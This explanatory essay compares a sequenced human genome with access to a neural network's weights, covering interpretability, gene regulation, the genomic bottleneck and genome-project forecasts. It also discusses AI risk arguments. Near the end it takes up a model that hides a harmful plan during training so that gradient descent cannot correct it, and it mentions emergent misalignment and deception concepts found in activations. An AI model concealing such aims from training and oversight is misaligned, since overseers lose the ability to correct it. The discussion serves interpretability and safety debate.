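# Does having a neural network's weights resemble having a sequenced genome?

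## Genomes, model weights and the comparison between them

The human genome is the complete DNA sequence of a human being, about 3.1 billion chemical letters in one set. The Human Genome Project read nearly all of it between 1990 and 2003, but biologists still argue over what most of it does. Companies that build artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, seem to be in a similar position. They have every number in their models and can copy or change any of them, but they understand little of what those numbers do. People who expect AI to end in disaster have made this comparison, and so have people who build tools for looking inside AI models, who find it encouraging. How far it supports either group depends on how DNA and neural networks work.

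### DNA, genes and variants

DNA is a long, double-stranded molecule. Each strand is a sequence of chemical bases of four kinds, written A, C, G and T, and their order carries hereditary information. The human genome is divided into 23 chromosomes, and most cells contain two copies of the set, one from each parent. Nearly every cell in a body has the same DNA, as the US National Library of Medicine explains in MedlinePlus' *Cells and DNA*. A muscle cell differs from a skin cell because the two use different parts of that DNA.

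A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into a working product, usually a protein. When the product is a protein, an enzyme first moves along the gene and builds a matching strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. A larger molecular machine, the ribosome, then moves along the RNA and assembles the protein. Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes. The protein-coding share of human DNA is about 1 percent according to MedlinePlus, and barely 2 percent according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026).

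Some of the rest is regulatory DNA, which controls when and where a cell uses its genes. A promoter sits just ahead of a gene and is where the copying enzyme attaches. Enhancers attract proteins that help the copying start, and silencers attract proteins that suppress it. An enhancer can lie millions of letters away from the gene it acts on, with other genes in between. The genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. Many enhancers may act on one gene, and one enhancer may act on several genes. Most enhancers respond only to a particular combination of proteins, so the same enhancer can be active in one cell and inactive in another. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine that it is "embarrassing" that, 25 years after the Human Genome Project, biologists do not know where all the enhancers are, what they do or which genes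 they control.

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. Any two people's genomes are about 99.6 percent identical, according to *Human Genomic Variation*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Most variants are differences in a single letter, such as a C in one person where another has a T. Compared with a standard reference sequence, a typical person's genome has about 5 million of these, plus 600,000 small insertions and deletions and about 25,000 larger changes. The larger changes account for most of the roughly 27 million letters that differ. Most variants don't affect how a person's genome works.

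A trait is any measurable property of an organism, such as height or a disease. Variants in a single gene determine some traits, like ABO blood group, and cause some diseases, like cystic fibrosis. But in diabetes and heart disease, many genes interact with one another and with the environment, according to NHGRI's *Genomic Variation Program*. A single variant may add only a little to a person's risk of these diseases.

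### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. A chatbot first converts text into numbers, passes them through a long series of layers, and converts the result back into text. Each layer consists of many small units, and a typical unit computes

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$ values come from the layer before, $f$ is a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative results with zero), and the $w$ values and $b$ are the weights. The architecture is the plan of the whole: how many units there are, how they connect and which operations they perform. Architecture and weights together determine what the network computes. The results $a$ are the activations. They exist only while the network processes an input, and they change with every input, whereas the weights stay as training left them.

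Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. For a language model, the training program feeds in a piece of text, has the network assign a probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next, and computes an error, usually $L = -\log p$, which is small when the network gave the right word a high probability. It then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

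$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, until the outputs become good, and no engineer chooses the value of any single weight. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) puts the number of repetitions in the billions.

The code that trains a network is therefore much shorter than the list of weights it produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that contain what it learned. They conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far easier to understand than what those rules produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine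 Intelligence Research Institute make a related point in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a section of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They write that engineers can read the code that grows the AI, but the AI itself is the mass of numbers that comes out. An expert who insists that science understands AI may well mean the code, in which case the expert is right, but whether anyone understands the numbers remains an open question.

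### Five levels of knowledge

"Understanding" is too coarse a word for either science. A geneticist who can cure a disease knows a good deal more than one who has only found the gene behind it. It helps to distinguish five levels of understanding.

1. Full readout: every letter or every number is on file. Sequencing a person's genome usually costs less than $1,000, by NHGRI's figures, over a million times less than a couple of decades earlier. Meta publishes the roughly 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, for anyone to download.

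2. Which parts matter for a given trait or behaviour. Geneticists traced cystic fibrosis to one gene on chromosome 7, which they named CFTR. The network example comes from Transluce, an independent research lab, whose demonstration Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, another page of their supplement. The researchers asked Llama which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, and the model, like many others of its time, wrongly chose 9.11. They then looked up which activations had been strong, especially on the word "bigger".

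3. What each part does. The CFTR protein is a channel that lets chloride pass through the membranes of certain cells, and when it fails, thick mucus builds up in the lungs. Transluce had already recorded which texts set off each of Llama's activations most strongly, and had trained a second AI to summarise those records in English. Some of the activations behind the wrong answer turned out to go with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. Read as a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9.

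4. What a given change will do. A laboratory that reads someone's ABO gene can usually say what blood group a different version would have produced. In Llama's case, if the model was mixing up numbers with dates and verses, then suppressing those activations ought to correct the answer. The researchers suppressed them and it did.

5. How to change one chosen property and nothing else. In genetics, this would be an edit that cures an inherited disease and leaves the patient otherwise exactly as before. In a network, it would be a dial that turns down a chatbot's flattery and touches none of its other behaviour.

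The first level is of little use by itself. People cannot tell a working stretch of DNA from a random string of the same four letters at a glance, as Quanta Magazine's *The Poetry Fan Who Taught an LLM to Read and Write DNA* (2025) points out, and a printout of weights would be no more legible. The fifth level is hard in both fields because parts have more than one function. Two copies of the sickle cell variant cause a serious disease, while one copy gives some protection against malaria, so an edit that removes the variant changes two traits. The Transluce result also reaches only level four. Suppressing a model's activations for dates may well make it worse at answering questions about dates.

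The levels also don't have to be reached in order. Physicians used many medicines long before chemists could explain them, which is level four without level three. People have reached all the levels at once only with machines they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They say its engineers could have stated the exact meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing the number would do. Yudkowsky applauded the Transluce demonstration, but he measures it against that standard. He says that fixing the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial, and that having a rough idea of what millions of activations relate to is less than understanding one of them completely.

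Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network do. Most of its results concern activations, which bear on what a model is computing at a given moment. Explaining why the weights produce those activations is harder. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, researchers could pick many concepts out of a model's activations, including the Golden Gate Bridge, refusing to answer a question, and the option of deceiving the user. They could not pick out every concept every time. The field is therefore at level three for a fair number of parts, but there is no complete list of parts to compare that number against.

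### Who draws the comparison, and to what end

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Their book, as Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains this by comparing model weights to DNA. Parents know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how the newborn's DNA will translate into its behaviour, and engineers, they argue, are in the same position with the weights of the models they train. They conclude that people who do not understand what they have grown have little power to shape how it will behave, which could be fatal with a superhuman system. Kraus accepts that modern chatbots are fundamentally opaque but still finds the case for doom unproven, so the comparison alone does not establish the book's thesis.

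Yudkowsky and Soares also compare how much the two sciences understand. Biologists can link genes to particular traits, but they would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person will behave under a wide range of conditions. Engineers know even less about how weights relate to behaviour, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that biologists know more about biology than interpretability researchers know about AI, despite the "vast handicap" of being unable to read out the position of every atom at will. If they are right, better access has not led to better understanding.

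Yudkowsky and Soares's ranking is a judgement, and they offer no scale for measuring both fields. Their own explanation for it weakens its force, because biochemistry and neuroscience are much older than interpretability and have had far more money. By their guess, interpretability in early 2025 had about 0.1 percent as many people and 0.01 percent as much funding as the work of making AI more capable. A young field with little funding would be behind an old, well-funded one even if its subject were easier. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the gap only "in part" to age and funding and take the rest as a sign that the problem is hard, but nobody has worked out how large the rest is.

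The complexity of living things can also be used to argue against the book, in which a superhuman AI masters DNA and goes on to invent custom life forms. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* replies that some systems, including organisms, may be so complex that no one will ever fully understand them. On that view, the difficulty of reading a genome limits a superintelligence as well as its makers, and the book must explain why machines could easily engineer organisms that people can't understand.

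Robin Sloan, a novelist who keeps a notebook on technology, pairs the genome and the neural network as "two dashed hopes" in a July 2025 post, *How the universe stores information*. Around 2000, many people expected the map of the genome to change the world more than it did. It fell short because the path from DNA letters to the shape of a nose turned out to run through many other genes and proteins. AI researchers, likewise, can see everything in their models but find it very confusing. Sloan proposes a common cause, which he calls superposition. One gene can do many different things in different contexts, and so can one weight. Interpretability researchers use the word more narrowly, for a network that represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so that a single unit takes part in several. Sloan's looser sense is still useful here, because if the meaning of each symbol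 depends on what surrounds it, even a complete list of symbols leaves out most of what a reader wants to know.

The optimistic version comes from *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a July 2025 episode of *Training Data*, the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Eric Ho, founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, described a future in which engineers shape a network deliberately, as a gardener shapes a bonsai. Roelof Botha of Sequoia, who has done some work in genetics, said this sounded like the Human Genome Project. He said people first needed to read DNA and understand the building blocks of life, and now they edit it with CRISPR, a molecular tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to cure diseases and alter crops. Ho answered that his company thinks about the analogy a lot.

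Ho is confident because researchers have full access to networks, though Yudkowsky and Soares say this access has not helped. He argued that neuroscientists work hard to get any signal from a single neuron, while researchers on networks have "perfect access" to both neurons and weights. Some writers call networks white boxes for this reason. Ho predicted that the field would have it all figured out in 2028. He is building a company on this prospect, so his concessions deserve close attention. He said that the existing maps of networks are partial and that the technique behind them has "all sorts of flaws". Goodfire could steer an image model to add a dragon or a pyramid at a chosen spot, but it had not yet managed precise edits that produce a new model without unintended side effects. Ho also cited an experiment by Owain Evans's group that shows how badly the ordinary method can go wrong.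 After the researchers trained a model further on only insecure computer code, it began to praise Hitler and talk of enslaving humanity. This failure at level five was surprising because nothing in the training data was about dictators.

Botha's history also moves quickly over the step between reading the genome and editing it, which is understanding it. Reading was largely done by 2003 and editing now works for some purposes, but Bickmore's complaint in 2026 was about the middle step, working out where the controlling parts are and what they do. Gene editing developed without a general understanding of the genome. This is encouraging for someone who wants useful interventions in neural networks, but less so for someone who wants to know that a model contains nothing dangerous, because that requires knowledge of the parts nobody has thought to edit.

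Two claims recur in these comparisons. The first is that a full readout does not amount to understanding, so reaching the first level does not bring the other four. Yudkowsky and Soares, Sloan and Ho all accept this. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took the opposite view, telling the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, later admitted when pressed that it was not true, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount.

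The second claim is that understanding will come slowly, as it has for the genome. Ho expected it to take a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and they doubt that it can catch up while each generation of models is more complex than the last. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the possibility that understanding will never come, since a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. The genome could be good evidence for the first claim, because one clear case of a complete sequence that nobody can interpret is enough to show that having a readout doesn't guarantee understanding it. It could still be poor evidence for the second, because the speed of progress depends on what researchers can do with the readout,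 above all on how easily they can change one part and observe the effect, and cells and computer files differ greatly in that respect.

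## Theoretical arguments about what in an AI system corresponds to the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares compare DNA with a model's weights, but other parts of an AI system could correspond to the genome instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome holds rules for wiring up a brain. On that account, the weights look more like the finished brain, and the genome's counterpart, if there is one, is the training code, a short program that engineers wrote themselves and can read. The slow progress of genetics should discourage people who hope to interpret a model if its weights are like DNA, but neuroscience is the better precedent if they are like a brain.

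### Weights as the genome

A genome and a set of weights are both long strings of simple symbols that nobody wrote. Natural selection shaped the genome, and gradient descent shaped the weights. Both processes respond only to how well the whole performs, so neither string includes a description of what a given symbol is for.

Genomes and network weights are also both highly redundant. Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, its DNA sequence, from its phenotype, its traits. In *From genotypes to organisms*, Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) review computer models simple enough to explore in bulk, such as models of RNA folding, and find that many genotypes lead to the same phenotype. Some phenotypes have many orders of magnitude more genotypes than others. In a neural network, swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the computation exactly the same. A layer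 of 800 units has 800! possible orders, a number with 1,977 digits, and each order gives a different file with the same behaviour.

Development is a problem for mapping weights onto the genome. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that DNA is extraordinarily inert and acts mainly by bringing other molecules together. A human genome needs a fertilised egg already stocked with proteins, and then nine months of growth, before there is a baby whose behaviour anyone could observe. Weights have no such stage, since a computer combines them with an input to produce behaviour. Much of what the parents in Yudkowsky and Soares's example cannot foresee is development, whereas engineers can run the model. Doing so shows them how it behaves on the inputs they try, but not why, or how it would behave on other inputs.

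The two strings also differ in size, and here the genome is the smaller. One letter out of four takes two bits to record, so

$$3.1\times10^{9}\ \text{letters}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

which is roughly what an old compact disc holds, as the neuroscience paper *Lost in translation* notes. At 16 bits each, a common format, the roughly 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fill 16 gigabytes, about 20 times as much as the genome. A terabyte-sized model, the kind that the AI Frontiers essay doubted anyone could explain, would be about 1,300 times as large. File size is a poor measure of difficulty, however. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, according to Zador, and nobody supposes that a lungfish is 40 times as hard to understand.

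### Training code as the genome, weights as the brain

Lillicrap and Kording call a network's architecture, error measure and rule for updating weights its nature, and the weights themselves its nurture. They observe that the papers announcing AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, describe the design in detail but only indicate where the data came from. The design has a short description because people created it, while the weights take much longer to write out because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

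Zador reached a similar division by counting. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, few enough for its genome to list every one. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with more than $10^{3}$ connections each. Naming the target of a single connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a full list would need

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

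Specifying the brain's wiring connection by connection would take about 600,000 times as much information as the whole genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per connection and still gets $10^{14}$ bits, some 16,000 times too many. The genome must therefore contain rules that can be applied repeatedly as the brain grows. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression of wiring into rules the genomic bottleneck.

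The rules nevertheless carry a lot of specific behaviour. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Training code contains nothing like this, so gradient descent has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for this process as "supervised learning". In his view, the weights mix the innate with the learned, and present-day AI has no genome. *Why AI needs a genome*, a popular account from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory dating from the days of GPT-3, presents the lack of a genome as a defect to fix.

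Zador and three colleagues then tried to build the missing part. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the weights of a large one. Every unit in the large network had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The small network received the labels of two units and put out the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to imitate the resulting weights, had the small one regenerate the whole set, and started again. They were looking for a small network $G$ that minimised

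$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

Here $E_0$ is the error of the newly generated large network before any further training, $H$ is the size of the small network, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily size counts. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error.

On handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98 percent accuracy after ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 parameters generated weights for the large one that scored 94 percent before any further training, compared with 10 percent for random weights. With only 613 parameters, the small network generated weights that scored 79 percent. On colour photographs, a version compressed 92-fold started at 76 percent, compared with 89 percent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, compression of about 3,500-fold barely reduced performance.

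The method helped less with learning. Networks that started with these innate abilities did better on photographs at first but then improved at the same rate as the others. When the researchers used weights generated for digits on pictures of clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. Ordinary training often taught a simulated cheetah to tumble on its head or glide along on its back, which earned reward without proper running, but the versions that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues more generally that an error that survives the compression probably reflects something basic in the task or environment, since arbitrary quirks of training would tend to drop out. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to a recurrent network, one that feeds its activations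 back into itself. The compressed solutions again performed as well as directly trained ones. Oddly, under ordinary training, the weights for the easier of two tasks within each module were less compressible.

These experiments show that a short code can hold a lot of competent behaviour. They are weaker evidence about real genomes, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. Their procedure writes what the large network has learned back into the small one, as if children could inherit what their parents had studied. It also uses gradients, which evolution does not.

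They also make the two mappings harder to tell apart, because the artificial genome is itself a neural network with 1,973 weights. Having few weights doesn't by itself make a network legible. Lillicrap and Kording had already noted that researchers could shrink image classifiers to about 100,000 numbers without making them understandable in any meaningful sense. Training code is legible because people wrote it, whereas nobody wrote the genome. So the second mapping gets the relative sizes right, since a small set of instructions produces something much larger, but it pairs the genome with the one part of an AI system that is easy to understand.

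### The genome as a compressed generative model

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, and Nick Cheney, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, run the comparison in the other direction and use neural networks to explain DNA. Their model is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. One half, the encoder $e$, turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$. The other half, the decoder $d$, turns the list back into an image:

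$$z = e(x), \qquad \hat{x} = d(z)$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as it can. The numbers in $z$, called latent variables, usually don't correspond individually to visible features of the picture. After training on horses, the decoder can turn new values of $z$ into horses that never existed. Mitchell and Cheney are referring to the variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution over values of $z$, so the decoder has to produce a sensible picture from any probable value. They match the parts as follows.

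| Variational autoencoder | Biology, according to Mitchell and Cheney |
|---|---|
| Latent variables | The letters of DNA, acting in combination |
| Units and connections | Genes, and the effects genes have on one another's activity |
| Weights | How strongly regulatory molecules bind to their target sites |
| Encoder and its training | Evolution by natural selection |
| Decoder | The cells of the growing embryo |
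| Successive layers of the decoder | The succession of cell types during development |
| Newly generated image | A new individual of the species |

In Mitchell and Cheney's scheme, DNA supplies both the latent variables and the weights of an autoencoder. The latent variables are activations, which the encoder computes afresh for each image, while the weights stay the same across images. A single genome then works like both the code for one picture and the model that can draw every picture of that kind. Mitchell and Cheney partly anticipate this objection. They chose DNA letters for the middle layer to emphasise storage and compression, and they allow that recurring patterns of letters might serve as well. They also deny that an organism is literally an autoencoder and claim only that the two share some abstract principles.

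The scheme is still useful as an account of genetics because it suggests how breeders can raise one trait in a population while leaving the averages of other traits alone, even though most traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects and most variants affect several traits. Mitchell and Cheney point to image generators that can alter a face's age while keeping its expression. Age corresponds to a combination of latent variables rather than a single one, and that combination can be at right angles to the one for expression. If genomes work the same way, the fifth level of knowledge, changing one property and nothing else, may be reachable for some traits even though no individual letter has a meaning by itself.

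Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge limits to their scheme. A new network begins with random weights, while an animal inherits a model that evolution has already trained. An autoencoder's decoder exists before it receives any code, but an embryo has to build its decoder as it develops, with each new type of cell reading parts of the genome that earlier cells could not. Much of development also results from physical processes, such as protein folding and membrane tension, that the genome does not need to encode.

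### Ball's case against blueprints and algorithms

In a 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, the science writer Philip Ball argues that every comparison between the genome and human technology fails. The blueprint comparison is the easiest to reject, because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, while no stretch of DNA corresponds to a nose.

Ball bases his argument against the algorithm on how cells control their genes. In bacteria, a control protein fits its site on the DNA like a key in a lock and turns a gene on or off. In humans, these proteins bind more loosely, and the same one can activate a gene in one cell type and suppress it in another. The DNA's physical shape also matters, because genes in tightly packed stretches are mostly inactive, and a protein motor called cohesin pulls out loops that bring distant stretches together. Cells attach chemical marks that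 alter the packing, and they copy the marks when they divide. After a cell has copied a gene into RNA, it may destroy the copy before making any protein from it, or splice it differently and make a different protein. The molecules that do all this are themselves products of the genome, so the system keeps acting on itself. Ball prefers the geneticist Barbara McClintock's description of the genome, from her 1983 Nobel lecture, as "a highly sensitive organ of the cell".

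Ball argues, in part, that the genome cannot be an algorithm because it does not produce the same outcome in every situation. That does not rule out an algorithm, because ordinary programs also respond to their inputs. A chatbot, for example, uses an algorithm to give different answers to different questions.

Ball's stronger point is that a cell stores information outside the sequence. The packing of the DNA, its chemical marks and the cell's stock of proteins all affect what the DNA does next, and none of them is recorded in the 775 megabytes of sequence. Diet, microbes and culture add further information. A weights file, together with the architecture, the input and any random numbers the program uses, determines what the network will compute. The first level of knowledge, full readout, therefore covers less of an organism than of a network. This weakens the genome as a warning, because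 missing data partly explains why biologists fail to predict a person from a sequence, but not why researchers fail to explain a network.

### What each science can do with its readout

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know a neural network's architecture, data, training goal and update rule exactly, and can record every weight, activation and gradient. Few fast-moving sciences have similar access to what they study. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since billions of known quantities interact in ways that no one can yet summarise. The theory they expect would predict broad features of training, such as how error falls as models grow. They leave the workings of particular models to interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning, and they call their own field its physics.

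A researcher with access to a model's weights can run the model a thousand times from the same starting point. If the input and random numbers are the same, it will do the same thing each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Biologists can't repeat experiments on living things this exactly. Ball reports that the machinery controlling genes never does quite the same thing in any two cells, even two skin cells, and genetically identical animals in nearly identical surroundings still turn out differently. A researcher can also set any weight to any value and undo the change a second later, whereas a geneticist who edits a cell must get the editing molecules into it, check that they cut in the right place, and wait.

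Gradients are the largest advantage of having a network's weights, and genetics has no equivalent. With a few times the computation needed to run Llama 3.1 8B once, a researcher can learn how a slight change to each weight would affect a chosen quantity. To do something comparable with DNA, a geneticist could test every single-letter replacement, but that would take 9.3 billion edited genomes, three for each letter, and would leave out combinations of changes. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, so it does not reach the fourth level, which is knowing what any given change will do.

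One advantage geneticists have is that the genome is divided into identifiable parts. A gene has a beginning, an end and a location, and CFTR is on chromosome 7 in everyone. Weights have positions too, but these don't carry over from one model to another. Reordering a network's units along with their connections doesn't affect its output, so the five-millionth weight in one network need not correspond to the five-millionth in another, even if both had the same training data.

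Geneticists have another advantage in the genetic code, which biologists worked out in the 1960s. Each group of three letters in the protein-coding part of a gene specifies one building block of a protein or a stop. As Mitchell and Cheney put it, every such gene is literally a blueprint for its protein. Nobody has a comparable dictionary for translating groups of weights into parts. The genetic code helps geneticists only in part, however, because it covers only what proteins are made of, and regulatory DNA follows no such fixed code.

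Evolution also provides geneticists with natural comparisons. When two related species differ in one habit, as deer mice do in how they burrow, geneticists have a limited set of DNA differences to search. Stretches of sequence that have barely changed over millions of years of separate evolution probably have a function. Within our own species, each person carries millions of variants, and that combination has been tested in a living body. Researchers can create variation among neural networks by retraining from different random starts or by training one model further on different data. But they can afford few such repeats for the largest models, and the resulting networks have not been through a long history of selection.

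The human genome also changes little over time. Modern humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years, and a finding about the CFTR gene remains valid. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording listed AlexNet, AlphaGo and the language model GPT-2 as systems that nobody understood. All three are now obsolete, and developers replace their leading models every few months, so researchers must check each time whether an old finding holds for the new model. Simon and colleagues give some grounds for expecting that many will, since networks built for different purposes often develop similar internal representations. If that pattern continues, researchers would not have to start over with each model and could learn about new networks from old ones, much as they learn about humans from mice.

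### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose argued that people's access to the inside of a neural network is a reason for optimism about AI. She introduced this "white box" argument in a September 2023 post, *AI pause will likely backfire*, and developed it later that year with Quintin Pope in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay's central passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope wrote that parents shape children with examples, rewards and punishments, which work from outside on a brain that nobody can read or rewire. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, an optimisation algorithm could calculate exactly which connections to alter to produce the desired behaviour. Belrose and Pope argued that people can do this with a neural network, and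 added that people also control everything the network perceives and can reset its memory between experiments.

Soares granted that having the weights is a reason for hope, but said that having them is far from understanding them and that interpretability research was moving slowly. He also expected insight into networks to help people build more capable systems before it helped anyone make them safe.

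The first half of that reply misses Belrose and Pope's argument, which is about control by gradients. A gradient works whether or not anyone knows what the weights mean. Farmers similarly changed wheat and dogs enormously by selective breeding, thousands of years before anyone had heard of DNA. Breeding is much less precise than gradient training, since a breeder can only accept or reject a whole organism, while a gradient gives a separate correction for every weight. If breeding worked that well without knowledge of the genome, then not knowing what the weights mean doesn't show that gradient training must fail.

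Byrnes wanted everyone to drop the terms "black box" and "white box", because different fields use them differently, and proposed two facts that both sides should accept. The first is that people can inspect and alter every weight in a language model and run gradient descent on it, which they cannot do even with a mouse. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". He thought neither fact alone should make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

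Byrnes's main objection was that the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while they work on a problem, whereas a person's brain changes slightly even during ten minutes of thinking about a hard question. If powerful AI learned continuously like this, even reading the news could cast doubt on the results of earlier experiments on it. Researchers would lose the ability to repeat experiments exactly, one of their main advantages over biologists. Byrnes also questioned the essay's reliance on the simplicity of human innate drives. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would fit in a few hundred lines of code, but their simplicity doesn't help yet because nobody knows what that code is.

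The genome comparison bears on this dispute where control depends on knowing what is inside the model. Gradient descent reduces an error that somebody has chosen to measure. Belrose and Pope argued that it would also remove a secret plan to kill people, because the circuits carrying the plan could be better used to improve the model's performance. Byrnes answered that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, though he suspected that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. If a model behaved well on every training example while carrying a plan that would show only in some other situation, gradient descent might have little or no measured error to correct. To find the plan, someone would have to recognise it in the weights or activations, or happen to create the situation that triggers it.

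## Forecasts for the Human Genome Project and for reading neural networks

Soares expects interpretability to progress slowly, while Ho expects it to succeed by 2028. Geneticists made similar forecasts around 2000, and most of their deadlines have passed. They were nearly right about when they would finish sequencing the genome and how cheap sequencing would become, but far too optimistic about how soon doctors could use it to predict and treat common diseases.

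### What geneticists promised

Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to sequence DNA, made the most famous promise. In his 1992 essay "A Vision of the Grail", he wrote that the genome's three billion letters would fit on a compact disc, and that people would be able to pull the disc from a pocket and say, "Here is a human being; it's me!" He was right that the letters would fit on a disc. He had been more cautious earlier, in *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing*, where he warned that the sequence alone would not show what the genes were or how they functioned.

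The geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the later essay, and several books in the same spirit, in The New York Review of Books. He recalled hearing a leading molecular biologist claim that he could compute an organism, including its behaviour, from its complete DNA sequence with a large enough computer. Lewontin's counterexample was the number of sensory hairs on a fruit fly. A fly's left and right sides have the same genes and grow in the same surroundings, but their hair counts differ about as much as those of separate flies. The difference comes from chance events in growing cells, so no computer could predict it from the DNA.

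Gilbert and Lewontin gave no dates for their forecasts, but Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, set his in 2010. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) told Massachusetts doctors about an imaginary patient named John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48. John takes 15 genetic tests from one cheek swab and learns a week later that his lifetime risk is 70 percent for coronary artery disease, 40 percent for lung cancer and 23 percent for colon cancer, all well above average, while his risks of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's are low. His doctor prescribes a drug regimen based on his genes and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45, and John is alarmed enough to quit smoking. Collins labelled some of the genes in John's results as hypothetical and said that new treatments, unlike tests,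 would generally need many more years of research.

The same lecture contained a reason to doubt John's results. Hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron, affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent. It seemed ideal for genetic screening because one small change in one gene causes most cases and doctors can treat it by removing blood. But some people with the altered gene had no detectable symptoms while others suffered severe organ damage, and doctors could not use the test to tell them apart. Since doctors could not predict the course of a disease from one well-studied gene, they had little reason to expect precise figures by 2010 for diseases that involve many unknown genes.

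On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the whole genome. He said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). He predicted that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years", and called it "conceivable" that his audience's grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation. Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

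In the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), a reporter then asked Collins and Venter when the breakthroughs would come. Venter said nobody could predict which diseases would benefit first, and that the ones people cared about most might take longest, because scientists would have to understand how some 50,000 genes work together. He had already said that characterising the genes would take "most of this century". Collins, by contrast, predicted that within 10 years anyone would be able to find out their genetic risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, and that in perhaps 15 or 20 years there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine".

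Both men also said that the sequence would be hard to interpret by itself. Venter called a single genome "not all that useful" until scientists could compare it with those of mice, dogs and chimpanzees, and Collins agreed. The leaders of the two projects knew that having the full sequence was different from understanding it, but Collins misjudged how long the remaining work would take.

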